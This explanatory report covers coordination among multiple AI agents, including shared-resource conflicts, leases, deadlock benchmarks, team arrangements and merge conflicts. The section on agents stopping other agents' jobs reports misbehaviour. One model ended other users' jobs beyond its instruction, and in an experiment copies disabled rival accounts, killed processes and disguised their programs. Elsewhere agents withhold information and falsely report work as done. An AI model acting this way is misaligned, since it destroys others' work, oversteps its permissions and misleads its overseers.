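Either Enactor would have been harmless alone. Amazon had made each update a transaction, so two Enactors couldn't update the same address at once. But the Enactor checked the plan's age only once, before the transaction.

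### A check must hold at the moment of writing

The check and the change therefore have to be a single step. Suppose the old plan is number 100 and the new one is 110. The slow Enactor should send the instruction "publish plan 100 only if the current plan's number is below 100". The address system would compare the numbers as it made the change, find 110, and reject the change. The clean-up needs a similar condition, so that it deletes a plan only if it is not in use. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

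If two agents sharing a budget both see $100 left and each places an $80 order, they overspend by $60, even though each checked the balance first. To prevent this, the budget program should subtract $80 as it approves the first order. Only $20 then remains, so the program refuses the second order. If the first order fails, the agent returns the $80 to the budget.

However, this rule would not have protected the canary. When B created it, geo still had the faulty version, so a check then would have passed. The copy became wrong two seconds later, when A repaired geo. A condition on a write protects only against changes made before it. For later changes, an agent must either be notified or recheck everything it relied on before it reports success. A would also have caught the problem if it had compared its opening list with the current one before finishing.

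### When agents want more than there is

Some conflicts arise because agents together need more of a resource than is available. Suppose the company's five agents share an outside service that accepts 1,000 calls a minute. If each agent makes 300 calls a minute, the service refuses 500 of the 1,500. If the agents retry the refused calls at once and keep making new ones at the same rate, the number of calls grows every minute.

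| Minute | New calls | Retries | Total | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

This assumes only one retry a minute, but agents can retry far more often. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job.

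**Reserved shares** cap the agents' combined use. If each of the five agents gets 200 calls a minute, together they can never exceed 1,000. But if the testing agent needs only 50 one afternoon, 150 calls a minute go unused while the release agent waits. A compromise is to guarantee each agent 100 calls and let all of them compete for the other 500. The owner can also put urgent work first, so that a security patch doesn't wait behind a cost report. This is easy when one organisation controls every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. An outside agent may have no reason to respect its share unless the service enforces it.

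**Delayed retries** help when demand exceeds a shared limit only briefly. An agent might wait one second after the first refusal, then two, four and eight. It should also add a random delay, because identical agents that are refused together will otherwise all retry at the same time. Suppose five agents share a limit of 1,000 calls a minute and each attempts 300 in the first minute, so 500 calls are refused. If demand then falls to 150 calls per agent, the agents make 750 new calls a minute, which leaves room for 250 retries, and the refused calls clear in two minutes. If every agent keeps needing 300 calls a minute, no retry schedule will help, and the owner has to buy more capacity or do less work.

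An **expiring lease** is a lock with a time limit, which frees a resource when an agent fails to release it. If the testing agent reserves a machine with an ordinary lock and then crashes, the machine stays out of use until a person notices. With a ten-minute lease, the agent has to keep renewing its claim, so the machine becomes free within ten minutes of a crash.

A slow agent may still be working when its lease expires. Suppose the release agent takes a ten-minute lease on a settings file and is still working after twelve minutes. The security agent has taken the next lease, and both now write to the file. To prevent this, the lease program can number the leases, and the system storing the file can reject any write with a lower lease number than an earlier write. If the security agent has already written with lease 8, the release agent's late write with lease 7 fails.

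### When every lease expires at once

Leases also contributed to the second half of the Amazon outage. Amazon's software for managing its physical servers needs a lease on each one before it can start new virtual machines there. It uses DynamoDB to renew these leases every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired across the region. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure put more work in the queue.

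A program can be busy and still make no progress. Suppose it can process 50 requests a second and 10,000 arrive together. The last one would wait 200 seconds, so if every request expires after 60 seconds, only the first 3,000 can succeed. The program may then spend its time on expired requests while their replacements pile up behind them. Admitting no more than 3,000 requests at a time would let all 10,000 finish in about 200 seconds.

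Amazon's engineers did much the same. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues, and about 75 minutes later every server had a lease. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. It has since said it will test this kind of recovery and limit incoming work according to queue length.

A later stage of the outage was a clear case of same-side harm. AWS's health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, found them unhealthy, and took working capacity out of service. The checks then alternated between passing and failing, which overloaded the checking system itself. Engineers stopped the damage by switching off the automatic removal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. A company needs the same protection against a faulty security agent.

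### Asking agents to share fairly

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents will hold back if they know about a shared limit. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could ask for between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total *S* came to more than 20, the server multiplied every request by (20 / *S*)², so the agents together received less than 20 units and the rest was wasted.

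If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the total requested, *S*, is 24 and the multiplier is 0.69. The agent that asked for 8 gets 5.6 units, 39 percent more than if it had asked for 4, and the others get 2.8 each. The total in use falls from 20 to 16.7. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2.

The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions: put their own task first, put avoiding overload first, or do both with no stated priority. The second and third worked better than the first, but none prevented overload, even though the agents got a report on the reductions after every round. Some agents never lowered their requests.

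The experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions for each instruction. It also rewarded each agent for the quality of its own output, which gave the agents an incentive to be greedy that an owner could remove. Still, a hard limit of 4 units per agent would have solved the problem, and the researchers suggest hard limits or stronger coordination. A limit enforced by the server also keeps working when the owner replaces the model.

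### Deadlock

Hard limits don't prevent deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models on a classic deadlock puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

In the basic version every agent moved at the same time, without messages.

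| Agent | Trials | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 30 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% |

Random moves probably did best because copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same choice, and here they fail whenever they all choose the same thing. The samples are too small to rank most of the models, and GPT-5.2's result may be no better or worse than chance. The definition of deadlock is also strict, since a trial counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even if an agent would have put its fork down on the next turn.

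Further trials changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst. One round of messages before each move made no clear difference, and 87 percent of trials still deadlocked. Three rounds brought the figure to zero in 20 trials, but took four to five times as many model calls. Deadlocks also fell to zero when even-numbered agents were told to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. Agents with this rule ate more often than agents that exchanged messages, and the rule added only one paragraph to their instructions. Zero deadlocks in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent, but there is a mathematical reason to expect such rules to work.

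The general form of the rule is to number everything that agents can lock and require them to lock lower numbers first. Suppose the settings file is number 1 and the orders table is number 2. Without the rule, the release agent could hold the file and wait for the table while the database agent held the table and waited for the file. With the rule, the database agent has to lock the file before the table, so it can't hold the table while waiting for the file. This works for any number of agents, because each agent in a circle of waiting agents would be waiting for a higher number than any it held, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round a circle.

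The models date from 2025, and newer ones may avoid deadlock without help. An owner can still have ordinary software enforce the locking order, so that it doesn't depend on the model. The main limitation is that an agent has to know what it will need before it starts. If it later needs a lower-numbered object, it must release its locks, take them again in order, and check whether anything changed in between.

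### When agents want opposite settings

Sometimes two agents' goals require the same machine to do opposite things, and a lock or quota can't determine which goal should take priority. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, studied this on a simulated power grid at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A cost agent's goal was to run the diesel generators and discharge the batteries during an expensive evening hour. A resilience agent's goal was to save the diesel and charge the batteries in case of an emergency.

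The researchers ran 20 trials of each of three ways for the agents to reach a decision: negotiating directly, negotiating through an AI mediator, or using a fixed formula. The formula repeatedly took a weighted average of the two proposals and gave more weight to an agent that compromised. For example, an agent that halved its distance from the last average received double weight. The scores below run from 0 for an agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best.

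| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Splitting the difference at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference, because the agents cared about different things. The cost agent gave up most of its diesel in return for using the batteries. Direct negotiation was the most efficient, leaving little room to help one agent without hurting the other, but its results varied most from trial to trial. The researchers found that more structure made the outcome more consistent and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The gain in fairness depends on how the individual trials were spread. It doesn't show in the averages, where the mediator left the widest gap between the two agents.

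Agreement isn't guaranteed either. In one trial with the formula, the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge at all, and after ten rounds the system imposed the last average. An owner therefore needs to set a default outcome in case the agents don't agree in time.

The study covers one hour on one artificial grid, so its scores mean little elsewhere. Its methods are most useful when the agents belong to different companies that want to keep their aims private. A single owner can often do better by deciding how much money a unit of emergency reserve is worth. A program can then calculate the best setting directly, so two agents don't have to bargain over a choice that belongs to the owner.

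### Agents that stop other agents' jobs

Agents can also end each other's jobs on shared machines. Anthropic describes a case from inside the company in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 safety report on the model. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that was no longer producing useful results. The model also ended all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful.

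Anthropic writes in its later system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model recognises such actions as transgressive while carrying them out, so more warnings may not be enough. Incidents like this show that the harm happens, but not how often.

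Anthropic has also studied deliberate interference, in an experiment based on behaviour it had observed in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon treated each other as saboteurs, disabling each other's accounts, running scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguising their own programs so that they wouldn't be killed too.

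The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, often after an agent recognised that the others simply had conflicting instructions. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models weren't always more restrained, and the strongest sometimes locked the other agents out before making peace.

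Two precautions would have prevented most of this damage. First, an agent's account should let it stop only jobs that it started or that a person has named individually. The system should refuse a command that would stop 40 jobs when the request concerned one. Second, an agent should take a lease on a task before starting it. A second agent would then find that another agent was already rewriting the program, and could ask a person which language the company wanted.

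## Dividing the work and keeping each other informed

A lease on a task stops two agents from doing the same job, but someone still has to decide what the jobs are, who does each one, and which agents need to know about it. This is hard even when every agent wants the same result, and economists and computer scientists worked out why long before AI agents existed.

### Same goal, different information

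In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share one payoff but have different information. Each member needs a rule for acting on what it knows, and the team has to choose those rules together. Sending a message makes sense only if it adds more to the team's expected payoff than it costs.

Suppose the release agent and the database agent in the five-agent company both have to switch to a new order format at midnight. If both switch, the company gains $100. If only one does, orders fail and the company loses $300. Each agent knows only whether its own side is ready, which is independent of whether the other side is ready.

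| Chance that each side is ready | Expected gain if each agent switches when ready | Expected gain if they first tell each other | Value of the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$32 | $64 | $64, because without messages it is best never to switch |
| 99% | $92 | $98 | $6 |

Messages are most useful when agents can't easily predict what their partners will do. An owner can therefore make many messages unnecessary by giving agents fixed rules that make them predictable, like the rules for picking up forks in the dining philosophers problem.

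Two agents can also get stuck never switching, which gains the company nothing, because an agent that starts switching alone makes things worse. This is true even at 99 percent readiness, when switching together would be worth $92. To avoid this, someone has to choose both agents' rules at once. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a case of agents getting stuck in a game with a bridge that can collapse, where each agent waited for the other to step onto it.

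Team theory assumes that every member pursues the shared payoff, but AI agents may not. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the group's revenue, but several widely used models withheld information from the others even though they understood the task. The sender neither gained nor lost anything by sharing. A small bonus for sharing helped those models, while weaker models needed step-by-step instructions.

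### Why more confirmations never produce certainty

Messages can also get lost. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but doesn't know whether B received it, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

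No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a procedure guaranteed that the generals always act alike. Take the case in which they attack with the fewest messages delivered. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. Since the generals always act alike, the other one would attack without it too. They would then attack with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction. The only exception is a procedure in which they attack even if no message arrives.

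*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains that the generals lack common knowledge of the plan. Each must know the plan, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that he knows it, and so on without end. Messages that might get lost can't create this knowledge.

In practice, a few extra messages can make coordination nearly certain. If one message in ten gets lost at random, A can send six copies and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one copy arrives. This fails one time in a million. Confirmations are still useful, because a sender who doesn't receive one knows to try again or call someone.

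The agents avoid this problem if they don't have to act at the same moment. The database agent could accept both order formats for a week, and the release agent could switch to the new format on any day that week after seeing that it works. A lost message would then cause a delay instead of failed orders.

### Why agents can't just calculate the best plan

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2002) examines how hard it is to compute the best joint plan when agents act step by step and chance affects the results. If one planner can see everything, the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If two or more agents each see only part of the situation, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case within that limit.

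The difficulty comes from how quickly the number of possible plans grows. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions at every step and then sees one of two things. Its plan must specify an action for every sequence of things it might see. Over three steps that is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so each agent has 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible plans, and two agents have 16,384 pairs of plans. Over five steps, each agent has about 2 billion plans, and there are more than 4 billion billion pairs.

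An owner should therefore narrow the choices in advance, for example by giving agents separate tasks, instead of expecting them to find the best division of work as they go. However, the theorem is about finding the best plan in the hardest cases. Many real tasks have parts that barely affect each other, and a workable plan is usually enough. Agents could also plan as if they were one agent if they could instantly and freely share everything they saw.

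### The CooperBench experiment

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well real agents coordinate on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually involve the same code. For example, one feature might change how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same saving step. Programmers wrote the tests and a joint solution for each group of features, so every task can be solved.

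The researchers gave each of two agents one feature to build and its own copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. Afterwards the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. As a baseline, they gave both features to a single agent.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

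It is possible to split the work successfully. In the paper's later conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, mainly to agree on who would edit which lines. The messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in different ways, but had no significant effect on success. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, so the combined program failed. Dividing the lines is a form of deconfliction, which can't make two designs compatible.

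Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find the causes:

| Kind of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | One agent explained where it would add a list of filters. The other carried on as if the list would not exist. |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at particular lines and reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. |
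| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. |

The sample is small, and sorting failures this way takes judgement. But in the largest group, the agent had received the information but failed to use it, so sending more messages wouldn't have helped. A broken promise is easier to deal with, because the partner can ask to see the changed lines instead of accepting a report that the work is done.

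### What has changed with newer models

In May 2026 the benchmark's team published a rerun with the newer GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). One agent alone passed 56 percent of the tasks and two agents working as equals passed 51 percent, so the gap had almost closed. A pair with a leader passed 61 percent. The leader built one feature, combined it with the other agent's work and tested the result.

Better models are only part of the explanation, because these pairs could also see each other's code through Git. In CooperBench's comparison on 50 tasks, pairs that could only exchange messages passed 13, one agent alone passed 24, and pairs with shared Git passed 28. A newer model still did about half as well in pairs as alone when the paired agents couldn't see each other's code.

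The led team passed 31 of the 50. Its score fell to 20 without the shared task list and to 15 without the shared folder where agents could see each other's work. Removing a formal system of requests and replies raised the score to 35, which may be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) shows how large chance differences can be. Before the agents had written any shared notes, two coordination methods were identical in practice, yet their results differed on 39 of 100 tasks. Once notes existed, neither method did detectably better than no coordination. The led team's advantage over one agent is also uncertain, since CooperBench reported an advantage of only 2 points in another run.

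Bigger teams have become less of a problem for the best models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for simulated robots, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while one weaker model dropped from 16.9 to 7.7 percent. Messages only partly made up for the lack of a central view.

A newer model doesn't always share information without being asked. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a shared store but were not told to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 40 of 40. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store. An owner can have ordinary software record each agent's task and changes, so that sharing doesn't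 depend on the agents.

Enforcing good habits also works better than describing them. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. In one experiment, new agents passed 25.4 percent of the checks without earlier teams' rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when software also enforced them. Relic scored 79.1 percent on CooperBench, but that score excludes 183 pairs of features judged to be broken, so it isn't comparable with the others. On 47 feature pairs tested with the same model, Relic passed 28 and a single agent passed 26. In the benchmark's ordinary setup, two agents working as equals had done worse than one agent.

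### Hundreds of coding agents at Cursor

Much larger teams of agents have built whole programs. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, Cursor, January 2026) describes running hundreds of agents on one project. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents got only as much done as two or three. Optimistic concurrency control removed much of the waiting, but the agents then chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

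Cursor got better results after separating its agents into planners and workers. Planners divide up the project without writing code, and each worker completes one task without talking to other workers. Over almost a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several designs that Cursor tried before its final one. A plan fixed at the start made all the workers wait for the slowest. A single agent that planned, supervised, reviewed and merged had too many jobs, and it began stopping at random and declaring the work finished too early. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everything, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. In the final design, a main planner can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, and each worker sends its planner one report with its results and any concerns.

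The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that two of Cursor's planners sometimes built the same thing in different places without knowing it. Cursor's newer system makes agents record design decisions in shared documents and links the code to those documents so that software can check the connection. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. When Cursor had both systems rebuild a database program, the old one produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in two hours with one model, while the new one stayed below 1,000. The old system also had separate planners and workers, so dividing the roles wasn't enough to prevent the conflicts.

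Cursor is describing its own product, and it changed the models and instructions along with the structure. Its account is good evidence that large teams of agents can work, and it shows how they fail, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the planners.

### Sixteen agents and ten thousand

Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini ran a 2026 experiment without a planner, which he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents claimed tasks by creating small text files and had no other way to communicate. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

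This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But the kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this by changing the test. A new program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents' compiler had probably mishandled one or more of the selected files. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again without any more discussion between them.

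OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. Some groups tried to prove that the equations can break down, and others tried to prove that they can't. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and passed these between groups. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

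The Navier–Stokes work involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. The agents therefore did most of their work between messages. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work.

Duplicated work also does unusually little harm in a search for a proof. Two agents that try the same idea waste effort but don't break each other's work, and a proof checker can confirm the final answer. If two agents both move a company's database, they can break each other's work, with no equivalent checker to confirm the result.

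### A central planner or equals who negotiate

Company accounts can't separate the effect of a planner from the effects of other changes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison with nine models, in which each arrangement had the same tools and computing budget. In the central arrangement, one agent handed out work and combined the results. In the arrangement of equals, the agents discussed the task in rounds until they agreed. The table gives average scores on five of the six sets of tasks.

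| Task | One agent | Central planner | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The kind of task mattered much more than whether the agents had a planner or worked as equals. Financial analysis has parts that agents can research separately, such as company filings and news. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing them among agents only added messages. Both arrangements used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

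Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45 percent, but this is only a rough guide. On office tasks, a team of equals did better than a single agent that scored 63 percent. On the sixth set of tasks, command-line work, a team with a central planner did 19 percent worse than a single agent that scored only 34 percent. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

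In the same paper, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central planner. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The case for a leader is stronger when agents compete for something scarce. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents representing 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The agents had different users, so they didn't strictly share one principal, but the score was the total value of the finished work. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for all the researchers reached 64 percent of the best possible score, while separate agents reached 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't.

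As these teams grew, more agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader helped the Claude teams at every size. In a related test, where agents had to merge software changes before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. Much of a leader's value may therefore come from setting priorities, which an owner can do in advance.

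### Choosing an arrangement

Together, these results support a fairly simple rule.

| The work | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| One agent can finish it in time, or each step depends on the one before | One agent |
| It has many parts that agents can test separately | Equals who claim tasks from a shared list |
| Its parts overlap or compete for a limited resource | One leader that assigns tasks, sets priorities and combines the results |
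| It is too large for one leader | Sub-leaders who each own one part, with a shared record of design decisions |

The advice for very large projects is the least certain, because it rests mainly on Cursor's account. Agents that work together should always be able to see each other's actual work, because messages alone worked badly with both old and new models.

When one planner directs all the agents, its mistakes affect every one of them. Cursor's agents built a simple browser on a design that could not grow into a full one, which Lin blames on the original instructions. In CooperBench's teams with a leader, 87 percent of the failures were due to combined code that wouldn't run, often because the leader had merged it badly.

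Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose a project has 20 parts, and any agent that has to interpret the goal gets it wrong 5 percent of the time. If one planner interprets it for everyone, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 parts are wrong. If 20 equals each interpret it separately, on average one part is wrong, and it is practically impossible for all 20 to be wrong. But the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. A planner is therefore safer for a program that needs every part to work, while equals are safer for 20 separate reports. Equals that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, which would reduce their advantage.

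An owner can reduce the risk from a bad plan by having one worker try it before the others start. A reviewer also helps if it has the owner's original request, because a reviewer with only the planner's version will probably repeat the planner's misunderstanding. Workers also need a way to object. If three of them report that the database has no column with the name in their instructions, the planner should check the name before handing out more tasks.

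## Joining systems from different vendors

Dividing work among agents is harder when different companies built them, because the agents may interpret the same message differently. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off the California coast when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

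Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, identified the makers as two rivals, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the footage that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair. The boat that hit it appeared to be BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

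The only public explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both people and software were at fault. One of the problems was that the systems on board and the external autonomy software had stopped communicating properly. The person gave the same explanation for an accident in June, when a boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it.

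According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said a preliminary investigation of the June accident found that the towed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

No official account of the July collision has appeared. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but it has not said whether the collision was the reason. It is unclear whose software was steering each boat and whether the moving boat could detect the stalled one.

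Three Corsairs have since attacked a naval maintenance site in Iran, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise the same month. Neither event is evidence that the two models can now operate safely together.

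A right-of-way rule might not have prevented the collision. Under the international rules for ships, when the paths of two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way. The GARC came from the Corsair's starboard side, so that rule alone would have required the Corsair to move, even though it had stalled. The rules exempt a vessel that can't manoeuvre, but it is supposed to display a signal, which a boat with no crew and frozen software may be unable to do.

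### Merge conflicts on GitHub

Coding agents provide much more data, because anyone can replay their changes. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five AI products wrote for 2,807 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40 percent of the projects, at least two of these requests were open at the same time.

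The researchers chose one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and had Git try to combine the two changes. They limited each project to one pair because the ten busiest projects accounted for 91 percent of all overlapping pairs and would otherwise have dominated the result. Git could replay 716 of the merges.

| Who wrote the two requests | Pairs replayed | Pairs that conflicted | 95% confidence interval |
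|---|---|---|---|
| The same product | 601 | 119 (19.8%) | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 (41.7%) | 33.1–50.9% |

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The interval for different products is wider because it is based on fewer pairs. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably between 12 and 31 percentage points.

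However, the study doesn't show that mixing vendors causes conflicts, because the two groups of pairs came from different projects. Suppose pairs conflict 15 percent of the time in quiet projects and 45 percent in busy ones, whichever products wrote them. If 84 percent of the same-product pairs but only 11 percent of the mixed pairs came from quiet projects, the conflict rates would be 19.8 percent for same-product pairs and 41.7 percent for mixed pairs, as in the study.

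Some developers may also have given two products the same task to see which did better, and the two solutions would be likely to conflict. A fairer test would compare mixed and same-product pairs of similar size within one project, or assign products to tasks at random.

Mixed pairs, which involved two different products, made up only 0.5 percent of the overlapping pairs. If the sampled conflict rates applied to all the overlapping pairs, every 1,000 pairs would include about 197 conflicts between copies of the same agent and only 2 between different products. However, the 0.5 percent figure mostly describes the ten busiest projects. Products overlapped in 122 of the 1,129 projects with simultaneous requests, or 11 percent, and mixing may have become more common since July 2025.

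Xu and colleagues counted only textual conflicts, such as two agents changing the same lines or one deleting a file that the other had edited. Their rates underestimate how often two changes are incompatible, because Git accepts some incompatible changes, as in the earlier example where one agent renames a function and another uses the old name. The rates also don't measure damage, since Git stops a conflicting merge before it changes the main code, and some conflicts take only a minute to fix. In CooperBench, reducing merge conflicts didn't significantly improve the agents' success.

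*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested each agent's pull request against the project's main code, not against other agents' requests. Of 107,026 requests, 27.7 percent conflicted. The sample contains only unmerged requests, because Git keeps no record of conflicts resolved before a merge. The rate for all agent requests could therefore be quite different.

The study suggests that keeping each request small is a sensible precaution with any product. Requests that changed about 2 lines conflicted 10 percent of the time, compared with nearly 30 percent for those that changed about 25. Conflict rates also ranged from 15 percent for GitHub Copilot to 32 percent for OpenAI Codex, although the products may have done different kinds of work. The study can't show whether mixing products matters.

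### Why joins fail

Systems from different vendors can interpret the same data differently. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because its contractor's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while NASA's software expected newton seconds. NASA's software could read the files, but NASA underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. Drone boats could have the same problem if one company uses "stopped" to mean holding position and another uses it to mean drifting with the engine off.

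**Hidden assumptions.** A boat that stops when it receives confusing instructions is usually safe alone, but in a formation it becomes an obstacle. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a Navy exercise in May 2025 in which boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their inputs and stopped. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Four sailors warned that people could die if the software's configuration wasn't corrected, although the Navy said the exercise was safe.

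Agents from different vendors may misread each other's messages if they are updated at different times. Agent2Agent, the protocol for passing tasks between such agents, changed its message format in version 1.0. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains that the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". An agent with older software might not recognise the new status and could give the task to a second agent while the first is still doing it. An earlier version renamed the file in which agents publish their skills and address, so a program that looks for the old name may find nothing.

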